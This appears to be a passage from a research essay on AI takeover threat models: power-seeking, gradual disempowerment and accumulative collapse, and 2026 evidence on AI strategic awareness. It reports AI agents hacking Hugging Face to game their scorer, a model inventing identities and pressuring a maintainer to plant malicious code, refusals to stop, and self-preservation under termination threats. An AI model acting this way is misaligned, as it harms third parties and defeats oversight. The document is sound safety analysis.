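Carlsmith considers in a footnote whether one could make the same argument without mentioning planning or awareness. This version would start from a system that brings about a certain kind of result in a wide range of complex situations. If we should expect this behaviour to carry over to some new situation, and seeking power there would bring about the same kind of result, then we should expect the system to seek power there.

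An AI might have kept hospitals stocked through strikes, floods and shortages. During an epidemic, it could keep them better stocked by retaining its emergency authority after the ministry asks for it back. It will do so if its tendency to do whatever keeps hospitals stocked extends that far. The argument doesn't depend on what the AI understands.

Carlsmith finds this version weaker, partly because so much depends on the claim that the behaviour will carry over. He thinks the claim is plausible for systems trained in a wide enough range of situations. But by Richens and colleagues' theorem, those systems are also likely to contain an accurate model of their environment. So where the recast argument is most convincing, it may rely on awareness as an unstated premise.

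Carlsmith's other doubt is that training may also discourage power-seeking, since developers will presumably penalise any they can see. If the system learned to keep hospitals stocked *without* visibly overstepping its authority, its record gives less reason to expect that it would overstep it in an epidemic. He concludes that the argument is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning will develop.

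In a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman that Carlsmith uses as an example, evolving creatures could hide from predators among trees. According to the account Carlsmith relies on, which he had not checked against the original experiments, the creatures became so attached to trees that after reproductive age they starved rather than leave them. The tendency outlasted its usefulness, and no creature had to understand anything about trees, but the attachment was to one particular resource. An AI system with a similar tendency could be a nuisance to remove, but it wouldn't switch from trees to guns when guns became more useful. To predict that it would, one has to assume either that it understands what guns are for or that its training has already covered something very similar.

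### Losing influence without a bid for power

A more radical argument doesn't assume that AIs seek power either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI ever tries to take over.

The argument rests on six claims. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also be better than people at pursuing the harmful things these systems already reward. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying.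 Finally, if all these systems drift away from human interests together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle even to feed themselves.

The argument rests mostly on the influence people have without intending it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that roughly 60% of the United States' national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of its economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, so they have reasons to keep them healthy and reasonably content whether or not any manager cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this influence because we have never seen an economy without it.

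### A state that lives on AI profits

The mechanism is easiest to follow in public finance. Suppose a democracy raises 100 units of revenue a year, 85 from people's wages and purchases and 15 from company profits. Its government needs people who can earn a living and are mostly willing to pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this sort of need helped produce more responsive states, mass schooling and wider political rights.

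Companies then start replacing workers with AI, because competitors who do so can charge less. Revenue from wage taxes falls and revenue from profit taxes grows. Twenty years later the state raises 200 units, twice as much as before, with 20 coming from people and 180 from companies that run almost entirely on AI. A tax revolt that halved what people paid would now cost the government 5% of its revenue, down from 42.5%, even though no government has abolished anyone's rights.

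If few people still earned wages, the obvious remedy would be for the state to support the rest. This would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would make citizens depend on the state for their income just as they were losing leverage over its budget. They compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers.

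Each year the finance ministry makes choices such as whether to pay for a university or a power station for new data centres. The university used to pay for itself through its graduates' taxes, but the power station now brings in more. When the minister asks an AI adviser which would raise more revenue, it honestly and correctly names the power station. To answer, the adviser needs a model of construction costs and tax receipts. It doesn't need to know that voters lose a little influence each time the ministry follows such advice, and the minister may not know it either.

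The state also needs fewer people to carry out its orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and such refusals have sometimes restrained governments when nothing else could. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI-drafted laws might become too complicated for citizens to use in their own defence.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could last a long time and be quite pleasant, so people might see little reason to object until they were close to absolute disempowerment.

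Norway is an awkward case for this argument. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still thoroughly democratic, perhaps because its democracy was well established before the oil money arrived. Many countries that came to live on AI profits would also have been well-established democracies beforehand. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, offices and army. Its example shows that a democracy can survive one large source of income that doesn't depend on its citizens, though not what happens when the state hardly needs their work.

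### Collapse through accumulated damage

Other accounts end in ruin, with no functioning economy. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions come from many AI systems, spread through particular sectors before they reach society as a whole, and do more damage together than they would separately.

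Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts the information they would need to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

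No AI in this scenario has to foresee the collapse, but many people act deliberately. Criminals steal identities, governments spy on their citizens, and somebody or something coordinates the attack on the power grids. Kasirzadeh calls the attack AI-driven but doesn't say who was behind it. The attacker needed to know a lot about power grids but not that society had become too fragile to recover, and might not have attacked had it known. This fragility makes much of the understanding required for a planned takeover unnecessary, because an attacker with a modest aim can bring down far more than it intended.

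She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but gives less support to the claim that it would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within about a year. In her scenario, people lose control of the future in the sense that nobody has it, and AI isn't in charge of anything either.

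### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, gives more detail on active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, either because someone designed or instructed them to or without anyone intending it. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that give people little incentive to attempt it. Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive.

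Researchers have paid most attention to active loss of control that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only the power-seeking version, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Carlsmith gives essentially the same reason. In the state that lives on AI profits, the finance minister can switch off her adviser at any time, and it will not resist. But as with the health ministry's adviser, there may be no good replacement. All the resistance would come from people and organisations with something to lose, including companies that would complain or move their investment to a neighbouring country.

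Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition the minister has not lost control, because every off switch works. The 2026 edition of the safety report, whose definition *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, also covers cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Her country could meet that part of the definition, though it is debatable whether its AI systems are outside anyone's control when each of them obeys its owner. Testing each model separately for obedience would not reveal the problem.

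### Is any AI misaligned?

The finance ministry's adviser is not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, because nothing is wrong with its objectives. It answered the question the minister asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift can happen while each AI system does what its local instructions require. They use "alignment" for economies and states as well as for AI systems, and in their account the misalignment may be entirely in the economies and states. Strictly speaking, then, gradual disempowerment is a threat model of AI but not of *misaligned* AI, and nothing in it has to count as misaligned power-seeking.

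Misaligned systems could still make it worse. Suppose a welfare office's AI learns to maximise closed cases, and closes the files of people who can't work out how to appeal. This is misaligned behaviour without power-seeking, and Carlsmith would expect people to notice and correct it. They probably would in a state that depends on its citizens, but if the state no longer needed the claimants' work, taxes or goodwill, officials might know about the fault for years and never get round to fixing it. Ordinary faults could then do lasting harm even though no AI resists correction.

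Researchers also disagree about how much aligned AI would help. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better about the future if each AI reliably did what its designers intended, and he disagrees with Critch's focus on how systems serving different people interact. Kulveit and colleagues side with Critch and say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They still suggest developing AI delegates that could represent ordinary people's interests.

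Such delegates might usefully warn citizens early, but a warning does not remove the pressure to automate. A minister who understands that automation weakens voters may still automate, because her country will otherwise fall behind its neighbour. It also matters whom the AI serves, since an adviser perfectly aligned with the finance ministry has no particular reason to protect the influence of people outside it.

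### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the danger. He thinks they leave out the negative feedback that would slow this process, especially conflict and organised resistance, and so describe a society that moves towards catastrophe almost unopposed.

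New technology has often met such opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. People who blame AI for layoffs may also turn against it whether or not it was responsible, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they think it is failing.

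He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the *expected* arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of the economy.

The charge that these accounts leave out opposition is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the same economic pressure also weakens the means of resistance. A strike works only if employers need the strikers, and a tax revolt only if the state needs the money. An uprising often succeeds because soldiers refuse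 to suppress it. Companies that profit from automation can also spend more and more on influencing laws and public opinion.

The history of the Luddites gives some support to both sides. They organised quickly and bravely, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. British workers gained far more over the following century, through unions and the vote, while factories and armies still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who lost the first fight over AI might not get a later chance to make similar gains.

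This answer is convincing about late resistance, but it doesn't show that early resistance would fail. Suppose people's leverage starts at 100% and falls by ten percentage points a year as AI replaces them, while the share of people ready to resist starts at zero and rises by ten points a year. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of political pressure, which peaks at 25% after five years. If the government gives way only at 30%, the movement never succeeds. But if readiness rises by 20 points a year, the pressure passes 30% before the end of the second year. The numbers are invented, and real politics isn't so smooth, but the outcome could similarly depend on how quickly people organise compared with how quickly they lose leverage.

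Wages could make that race harder for people to win. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. People would therefore have the least reason to object when their leverage was greatest. They would keep some leverage after wages fell, because a few tasks would still require human workers, but they would have to act fast. Any restrictions they won would also have to survive competition from countries without such restrictions.

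Neither side claims to be certain. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could entrench whoever defeated it. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely but does not refute the proposed mechanism. Gradual disempowerment remains plausible if people fail to act while others still need their work.

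Another difficulty, which neither side discusses, is that overcoming resistance may require strategic awareness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. An AI that planned such operations would need a model of how people respond to attempts to control them, which is strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition, even if the AI faithfully served its government. Officials could instead supply that understanding themselves, as they always have. Either the AI or the officials must have this awareness unless opposition stays weak or economic pressure alone is enough to defeat it.

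### What takes the place of awareness

Carlsmith's main argument relies on an AI that recognises what power could do for it. Each of these accounts replaces this with something else, in most cases an assumption about people, and each also needs people to fail at something. The table includes Critch's Production Web and Christiano's correlated automation failure, which work similarly.

| Account | What replaces the AI's awareness | What people would have to fail to do |
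|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's recast argument | Selection: training favours behaviour that also gains power in new situations | Find the behaviour and train it away |
| Critch's Production Web | Competition: companies that automate less lose their customers | Tax, ration or close the automated companies |
| Christiano's correlated automation failure | Human dependence on systems that fail together | Keep enough staff and skills to manage without them |
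| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Competition to automate, which leaves people dependent on institutions that no longer need them | Organise while their work still gives them leverage |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Failure to correct: damage builds up faster than institutions repair it | Restore resilience before the next shock |
| Passive loss of control (*International AI Safety Report*) | Human dependence on decisions that people can't check or have no incentive to check | Keep important decisions slow and clear enough to oversee |

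## How much strategic awareness do AI systems show in 2026?

These substitutes are necessary only if AI systems lack strategic awareness, and by 2026 leading systems seem to have much of it. They know a lot about how power works, and they can account for the people and programs that oversee them in their plans. There are fewer clear cases of them seeking power without being asked to, and in the best-documented ones they sought it to complete a single task.

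### What do systems know about power?

Forecasting accuracy is a rough measure of how well a system models the wider world. ForecastBench, a test that Ezra Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, asks language models and people about events that have not happened yet, so neither can have memorised the answers. The questions come from prediction markets and from data on topics such as armed conflict, share prices and the economy. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected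 that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

By this measure, models forecast political and market events nearly as well as the best human forecasters. But Carlsmith's definition concerns what gaining power would change. Whether a government will fall by June is a question about what will happen if the forecaster doesn't intervene. A system planning a bid for power has to predict the effects of intervening, such as what that government would do if an AI bought its ports, and nobody has a track record on questions like that.

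Games come closer, because a player has to predict how others will respond to its own moves. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal in Europe before the First World War, against people who did not know it was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero predicted what the other players would do and wrote messages to win their support for its plans. But its model covered only six opponents and one map, so its strategic awareness was local.

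Crisis games are looser and more realistic. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a language model each ran one of eight fictional countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models announced intentions they did not act on and reasoned about what their opponents believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games.

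These models can clearly reason about deterrence, credibility and bluff, which are part of what global strategic awareness requires. It is harder to tell whether their reasoning is accurate. Their opponents were also language models, so a model that predicted its opponent well may have done so only because the opponent was much like itself. Real leaders have had nuclear weapons in many crises since 1945 and have not used them, which suggests that the games are a poor guide to what states do.

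Models also seem to differ less in what they know than in how well they can act on it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 tasks, scoring each from 0 to 1. All the models scored between 0.58 and 0.74 on knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear harm, but they differed much more in hacking and in working independently. The smallest, Qwen3-14B, knew about as much dangerous science as the others but was far worse at carrying out a long series of actions. These results fit the idea that reading a lot of text teaches a system about the world sooner than it teaches the system to act in it, though none of them concern knowledge of politics.

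### Do they use what they know in plans?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, grades 19 studies on eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of its authors independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would apply outside the laboratory. A study that failed any of these tests was labelled "speculative". One that mostly raised cautions was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings, and one that was mostly sound could be "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The labels rate the evidence and do not estimate how likely the danger is.

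Six properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training). Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study received a good rating for how well its findings apply outside the laboratory.

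The evidence on strategic deception bears most directly on planning, because a system that deceives strategically has to predict what somebody will come to believe. Of the review's seven assessments of strategic deception, four gave weak support, two were speculative and one counted against it. Most of the supporting studies had prompted the models strongly, so they show that models can deceive in pursuit of a goal but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so without such prompting. Stricter grading would leave deception as the only property rated weakly plausible, while more generous grading would raise both deception and agency to highly plausible.

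Strategic awareness is not among the eight properties, and a model could do well on all of them with only local awareness. The review also covers only systems released up to mid-2025. Its studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, yet it found only weak support.

Huang and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They multiplied each model's scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring to get an overall score, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. For comparison, a model that scored 0.5 on all three would get 0.125. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model completed a harmful objective and a second AI that read the record afterwards didn't notice.

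The scores predicted average failure rates well across the 13 models, with a correlation of 0.84. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 are from the Qwen family. For individual scenarios, the overall correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores explain about a third of the variation.

In one case, Gemini 3 Pro was running short of memory on a shared computer. It listed the other programs, worked out which were using the most memory, and shut down a competing AI agent. This looks like local strategic awareness, because the model accurately understood what it would gain from controlling that computer and used this in its planning. But its instructions had described shutting down rivals and fighting for resources as normal. All the scenarios in this part of the study gave the model some kind of harmful aim, so the failures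 show what models can do with such an aim, but not whether they would have adopted it themselves.

### Do they pursue power unasked?

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for strategic awareness. It put them in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and gave them routine maintenance jobs. Each job could be done without extra power, but extra power would have been useful. For example, a model that had to create a read-only account for an auditor could also give itself permanent administrator rights. Each run consisted of ten jobs in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per job.

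In some runs the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the automated tests, and in some they said they would review its work for shortcuts. They ran every model ten times with neither message, with each message alone and with both, for 2,800 jobs in total. An AI judge looked for self-preservation, unnecessary privileges, hoarded resources, unauthorised changes to the computer and concealment.

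The judge flagged 51 jobs, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those, or 1.4% of all jobs. The table gives each model's rate after a statistical correction for the judge's mistakes. It also gives the judge's average scores for two other behaviours, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately: exploiting the tests and refusing an order to abandon the work.

| Model | Power-seeking | Exploiting the tests | Refusing to stop |
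|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest rate of power-seeking, but some of it was probably confusion. The model could see the names of the jobs waiting in the queue, and after finishing one it often guessed what the next one involved and started it without instructions. The correction takes just under half a percentage point off most models' rates, so it would not remove errors that were especially common in one model.

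Claude Opus 4.6 gives a clearer example of planning to survive. When the researchers had threatened to terminate it, it often checked its pass rate and went back to fix earlier failures. In one run, it wrote that its pass rate was 69% and that it would try to get above 70%. It always finished its assigned job first and never concealed what it was doing. This strategic awareness was local, since it concerned one threshold on one computer, and an employer might even want the failures fixed.

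The threat did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged about 14 of 700 jobs when the models received neither message, 7 when they received only the threat, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but they don't support the idea that threatening a model makes it seek power.

Difficulty mattered more. Models sought power in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of jobs that took five turns or fewer. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns and had the lowest rate of power-seeking, though it completed at most 43% of its work. Much of the behavior the judge flagged may therefore have come from persistence at a frustrating task rather than a wider interest in power.

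Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include resisting termination, but their low power-seeking rates exclude cases in which a model refused to stop after rejecting a security alert that carried the correct code. Including these cases would make some models' rates much higher. But Opus reasoned that an attacker had stolen the code, partly because the alert arrived as an ordinary user's message, and the researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, which the system could not provide. It is hard to tell resistance to control from sensible suspicion in these cases, as it was with the shop agent that ignored a forged letter.

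To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it could detect overt power-seeking, but quieter behaviour would be harder to catch, and the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tuned the judge to ignore some unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and people checked only a sample of the jobs it cleared.

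Even at a rate of 1.4%, a company that ran 10,000 such jobs a day would have about 140 incidents a day. Each would be small, because the test offered power over only one computer. A model that would take control of a country's electricity grid, but saw no point in taking administrator rights on a test machine, would have scored zero.

Other evidence on whether models pursue goals unasked has a similar limit. Both self-preservation studies in the October review put models in an acute crisis. One tested 16 models in scenarios where a harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so it may have measured problem-solving. In the other, models behaved differently when they thought nobody was monitoring them, but they did so much less often once the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to their values. Neither study looked for slower strategies such as collecting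 resources or hiding abilities.

### Two episodes in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

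The test required each agent to attack a program through one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

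The investigators judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. The agents hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure to share. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell sharply within about a day, partly because many had reached the end of their runs and partly because they had found little about the scorer. An agent that wanted Hugging Face's computers for their own sake would have had more reason to stay.

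The aim was therefore local, though somewhat wider than each agent's own score. Some agents deliberately risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents built a working model of one another's abilities, remaining budgets and willingness to help. Their strategic awareness covered a small group of agents working on the same test.

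The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had found the answer improperly. Hundreds of them ended up inside another company's systems partly because of this mistake about a single program. They did not need an accurate model of the world, or even of their own test, to do harm outside the test.

The episode still counts as misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, since the agents sought access to other people's computers that OpenAI had not intended them to have. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. Even when an agent's goal concerns a single score, the means of reaching it can be far away, and on the internet the agent can try a distant computer as easily as a nearby one.

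The judgement about motive is based on the agents' written reasoning. Agents can write misleading reasons, but this reasoning is somewhat more believable because the agents tried to alter the records of their actions and showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. A more serious problem is that the investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced about 5% of the agents' activity. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

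The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later the same month. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Scientific American reports that the model researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and put pressure on one maintainer.

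AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real harm. According to Willison's extract, the agent chose this attack to solve the challenge. The aim was again local, and so was most of the understanding it needed, since the agent had to model a handful of volunteers and what might persuade them. But malicious code in widely used software can reach thousands of organisations that the agent never considered.

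AISI is unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it was pursuing a test goal while badly misunderstanding its surroundings. If it knew they were real, it was willing to deceive them for a score, which would suggest worse motives but greater awareness.

### Did broad knowledge arrive before broad aims?

One reading of this evidence is that AI systems acquired broad knowledge before broad aims. They can discuss deterrence and forecast elections, yet when they misbehave they are usually trying to pass a test, finish a job or avoid a penalty. They may therefore already have the global world model a takeover would require, but lack a goal that lasts beyond the task and the ability to use their knowledge reliably. If training later gave a system such a goal, developers could not count on its ignorance to protect them.

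This reading is plausible, but its claim about knowledge is less secure than it looks. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a higher level of competence than good forecasts and fluent crisis memos demonstrate, and nobody has shown that AI models reach that level in international politics. The claim about aims depends on what the tests could reveal, which is also open to doubt.

Test conditions can push the results in either direction. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI deliberately made its conditions permissive, with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI's agents faced very large numbers of impossible tasks, which are good at exposing cheating. These conditions probably raised the rate of bad behaviour above what ordinary users would see. The conditions in *SysAdmin* probably lowered it, because the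 jobs were short, were always the same ten in the same order, and offered little worth seizing.

Role-play is another possible explanation, especially for the crisis games and the simulated failures. In one of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the instructions cast the model as "supreme arbitrator over intelligence's forthcoming configuration". A model that then behaves grandly may only be continuing the story. The October review cites Summerfield and colleagues, who compare research on scheming AIs with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, when researchers were too ready to see human-like thought in what the animals did. Role-play explains much less about the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody had cast those agents as conspirators, and the break-in was real even if they were playing a role.

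According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In Huang and colleagues' study, models averaged 0.71 on tasks that included spotting monitoring software and identifying whether they were in training, testing or deployment. The October review's verdict of "weakly implausible" seems to contradict this, but the review covers older models, and its strictest study tested whether they could reason about their situation in a constrained environment. The reviewers also suspect that some models recognised familiar benchmark questions without understanding anything about themselves.

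Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but seeks power in 5% of the jobs it believes are real. Testers would see it seek power 1.5% of the time, close to the average in *SysAdmin*, while users would see 5%. Azarm and colleagues made their environment realistic and searched the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. The two episodes in July also point to the opposite error, in which a model mistakes the real world for a test and may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

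Huang and colleagues found that recognising a test does not necessarily lead a model to exploit that knowledge. The models averaged only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotaging the monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but rarely acted on it, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often. These results are mildly reassuring about current models, but they provide little evidence about a patient system with broad aims, which would show no more misbehaviour than a harmless one. The lack of evidence for broad aims mainly makes it less likely that there are systems with such aims that are too impatient or too clumsy to hide them.

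AI systems can also fail to apply their knowledge during long tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The agents that run shops have shown a similar weakness. An AI that understood world politics but lost track of its own plan after a week would have little usable strategic awareness.

The Hugging Face agents had partly overcome this by July. They kept several projects going for days. Before their runs ended, they passed on what they had learned, so the failure of one agent did not stop the rest. But they had hundreds of replacements, they could try again after almost every mistake, and nobody was trying to stop them for the first few days.

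## Are the threat models that need less awareness more likely in the near term?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face understood little beyond a test and one another. Since systems like that already exist, the threat models that need only local awareness seem likely to play out first. The reasoning has two premises:

1. A scenario that requires less of an AI has fewer ways to fail.
2. AI systems acquire lesser abilities before greater ones.

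If both are true, scenarios that need only local awareness should be more likely in the near term than scenarios that need global awareness.

The premise about ways to fail is appealing because of a rule of probability that applies only when one event is a narrower version of another. Adding a condition to an event can never make it more likely, so a takeover by an AI that understands world politics can't be more likely than a takeover by an AI of any kind. The rule doesn't show whether a ministry coming to depend on its purchasing adviser is more likely than a sudden takeover, because that dependence has conditions of its own, including years in which nobody replaces the adviser.

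The premise about lesser abilities is open to dispute because AI systems don't develop as people do. Bengio and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged", because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Language models could write fluently about nuclear deterrence before they could run a real vending machine at a profit. Gradual routes also require endurance, since an adviser that mixes up its orders every few weeks will not keep control of a hospital budget for ten years. Behaving dependably for a decade in one small part of the world may be harder than understanding a lot of it, so it isn't obvious which ability is the lesser one.

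### Fewer demands on the AI, more on people

A 2021 comparison covers seven prominent scenarios in which AI systems with unwanted goals could take control. It looks at how capable the AI must be, how much pressure people face to keep deploying AI, and which mistakes people must make. The seven include Bostrom's sudden takeover, Critch's Production Web and three stories by Christiano. In Critch's Flash Economy, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world among themselves. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, one AI in a world already full of capable AIs buys more hardware, improves itself faster than its rivals and eventually defeats them.

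| Scenario | What the AI must be able to do | Pressure to keep deploying AI | Mistakes people must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Bostrom) | Overpower the world from almost nothing | Matters little once the AI is loose | Build the AI, then release it or let it escape |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Overpower the world from a strong position | Enough for a first release | Build the AI, then share the breakthrough |
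| One project pulls ahead (Kokotajlo) | Overpower people and rival AIs with a leading project's resources | A race between projects | Concentrate research in one project with a large lead |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I (Christiano) | Nothing, because people hand over control | Strong | Automate widely and respond inadequately to warning signs |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II (Christiano) | Overpower the world after a crisis has weakened it | Strong | Automate widely and respond inadequately to worsening disasters |
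| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | Overpower the world from a strong position | Fairly strong, with much effort to fix errors | Automate widely and only patch the systems after small disasters |
| Production Web (Critch) | Overpower the world from a strong position | Very strong, with little effort to fix errors | Automate widely and respond inadequately to small disasters |

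In the fast scenarios, people make one or two bad decisions and then run out of time. In the slow ones, they keep deploying the systems for years, often despite plenty of visible damage. Part I of *What failure looks like* is the extreme case. Its systems need no ability to take over, so the story depends entirely on people continuing to hand them control. This is easier to believe because Christiano's story has few obvious disasters for people to react to.

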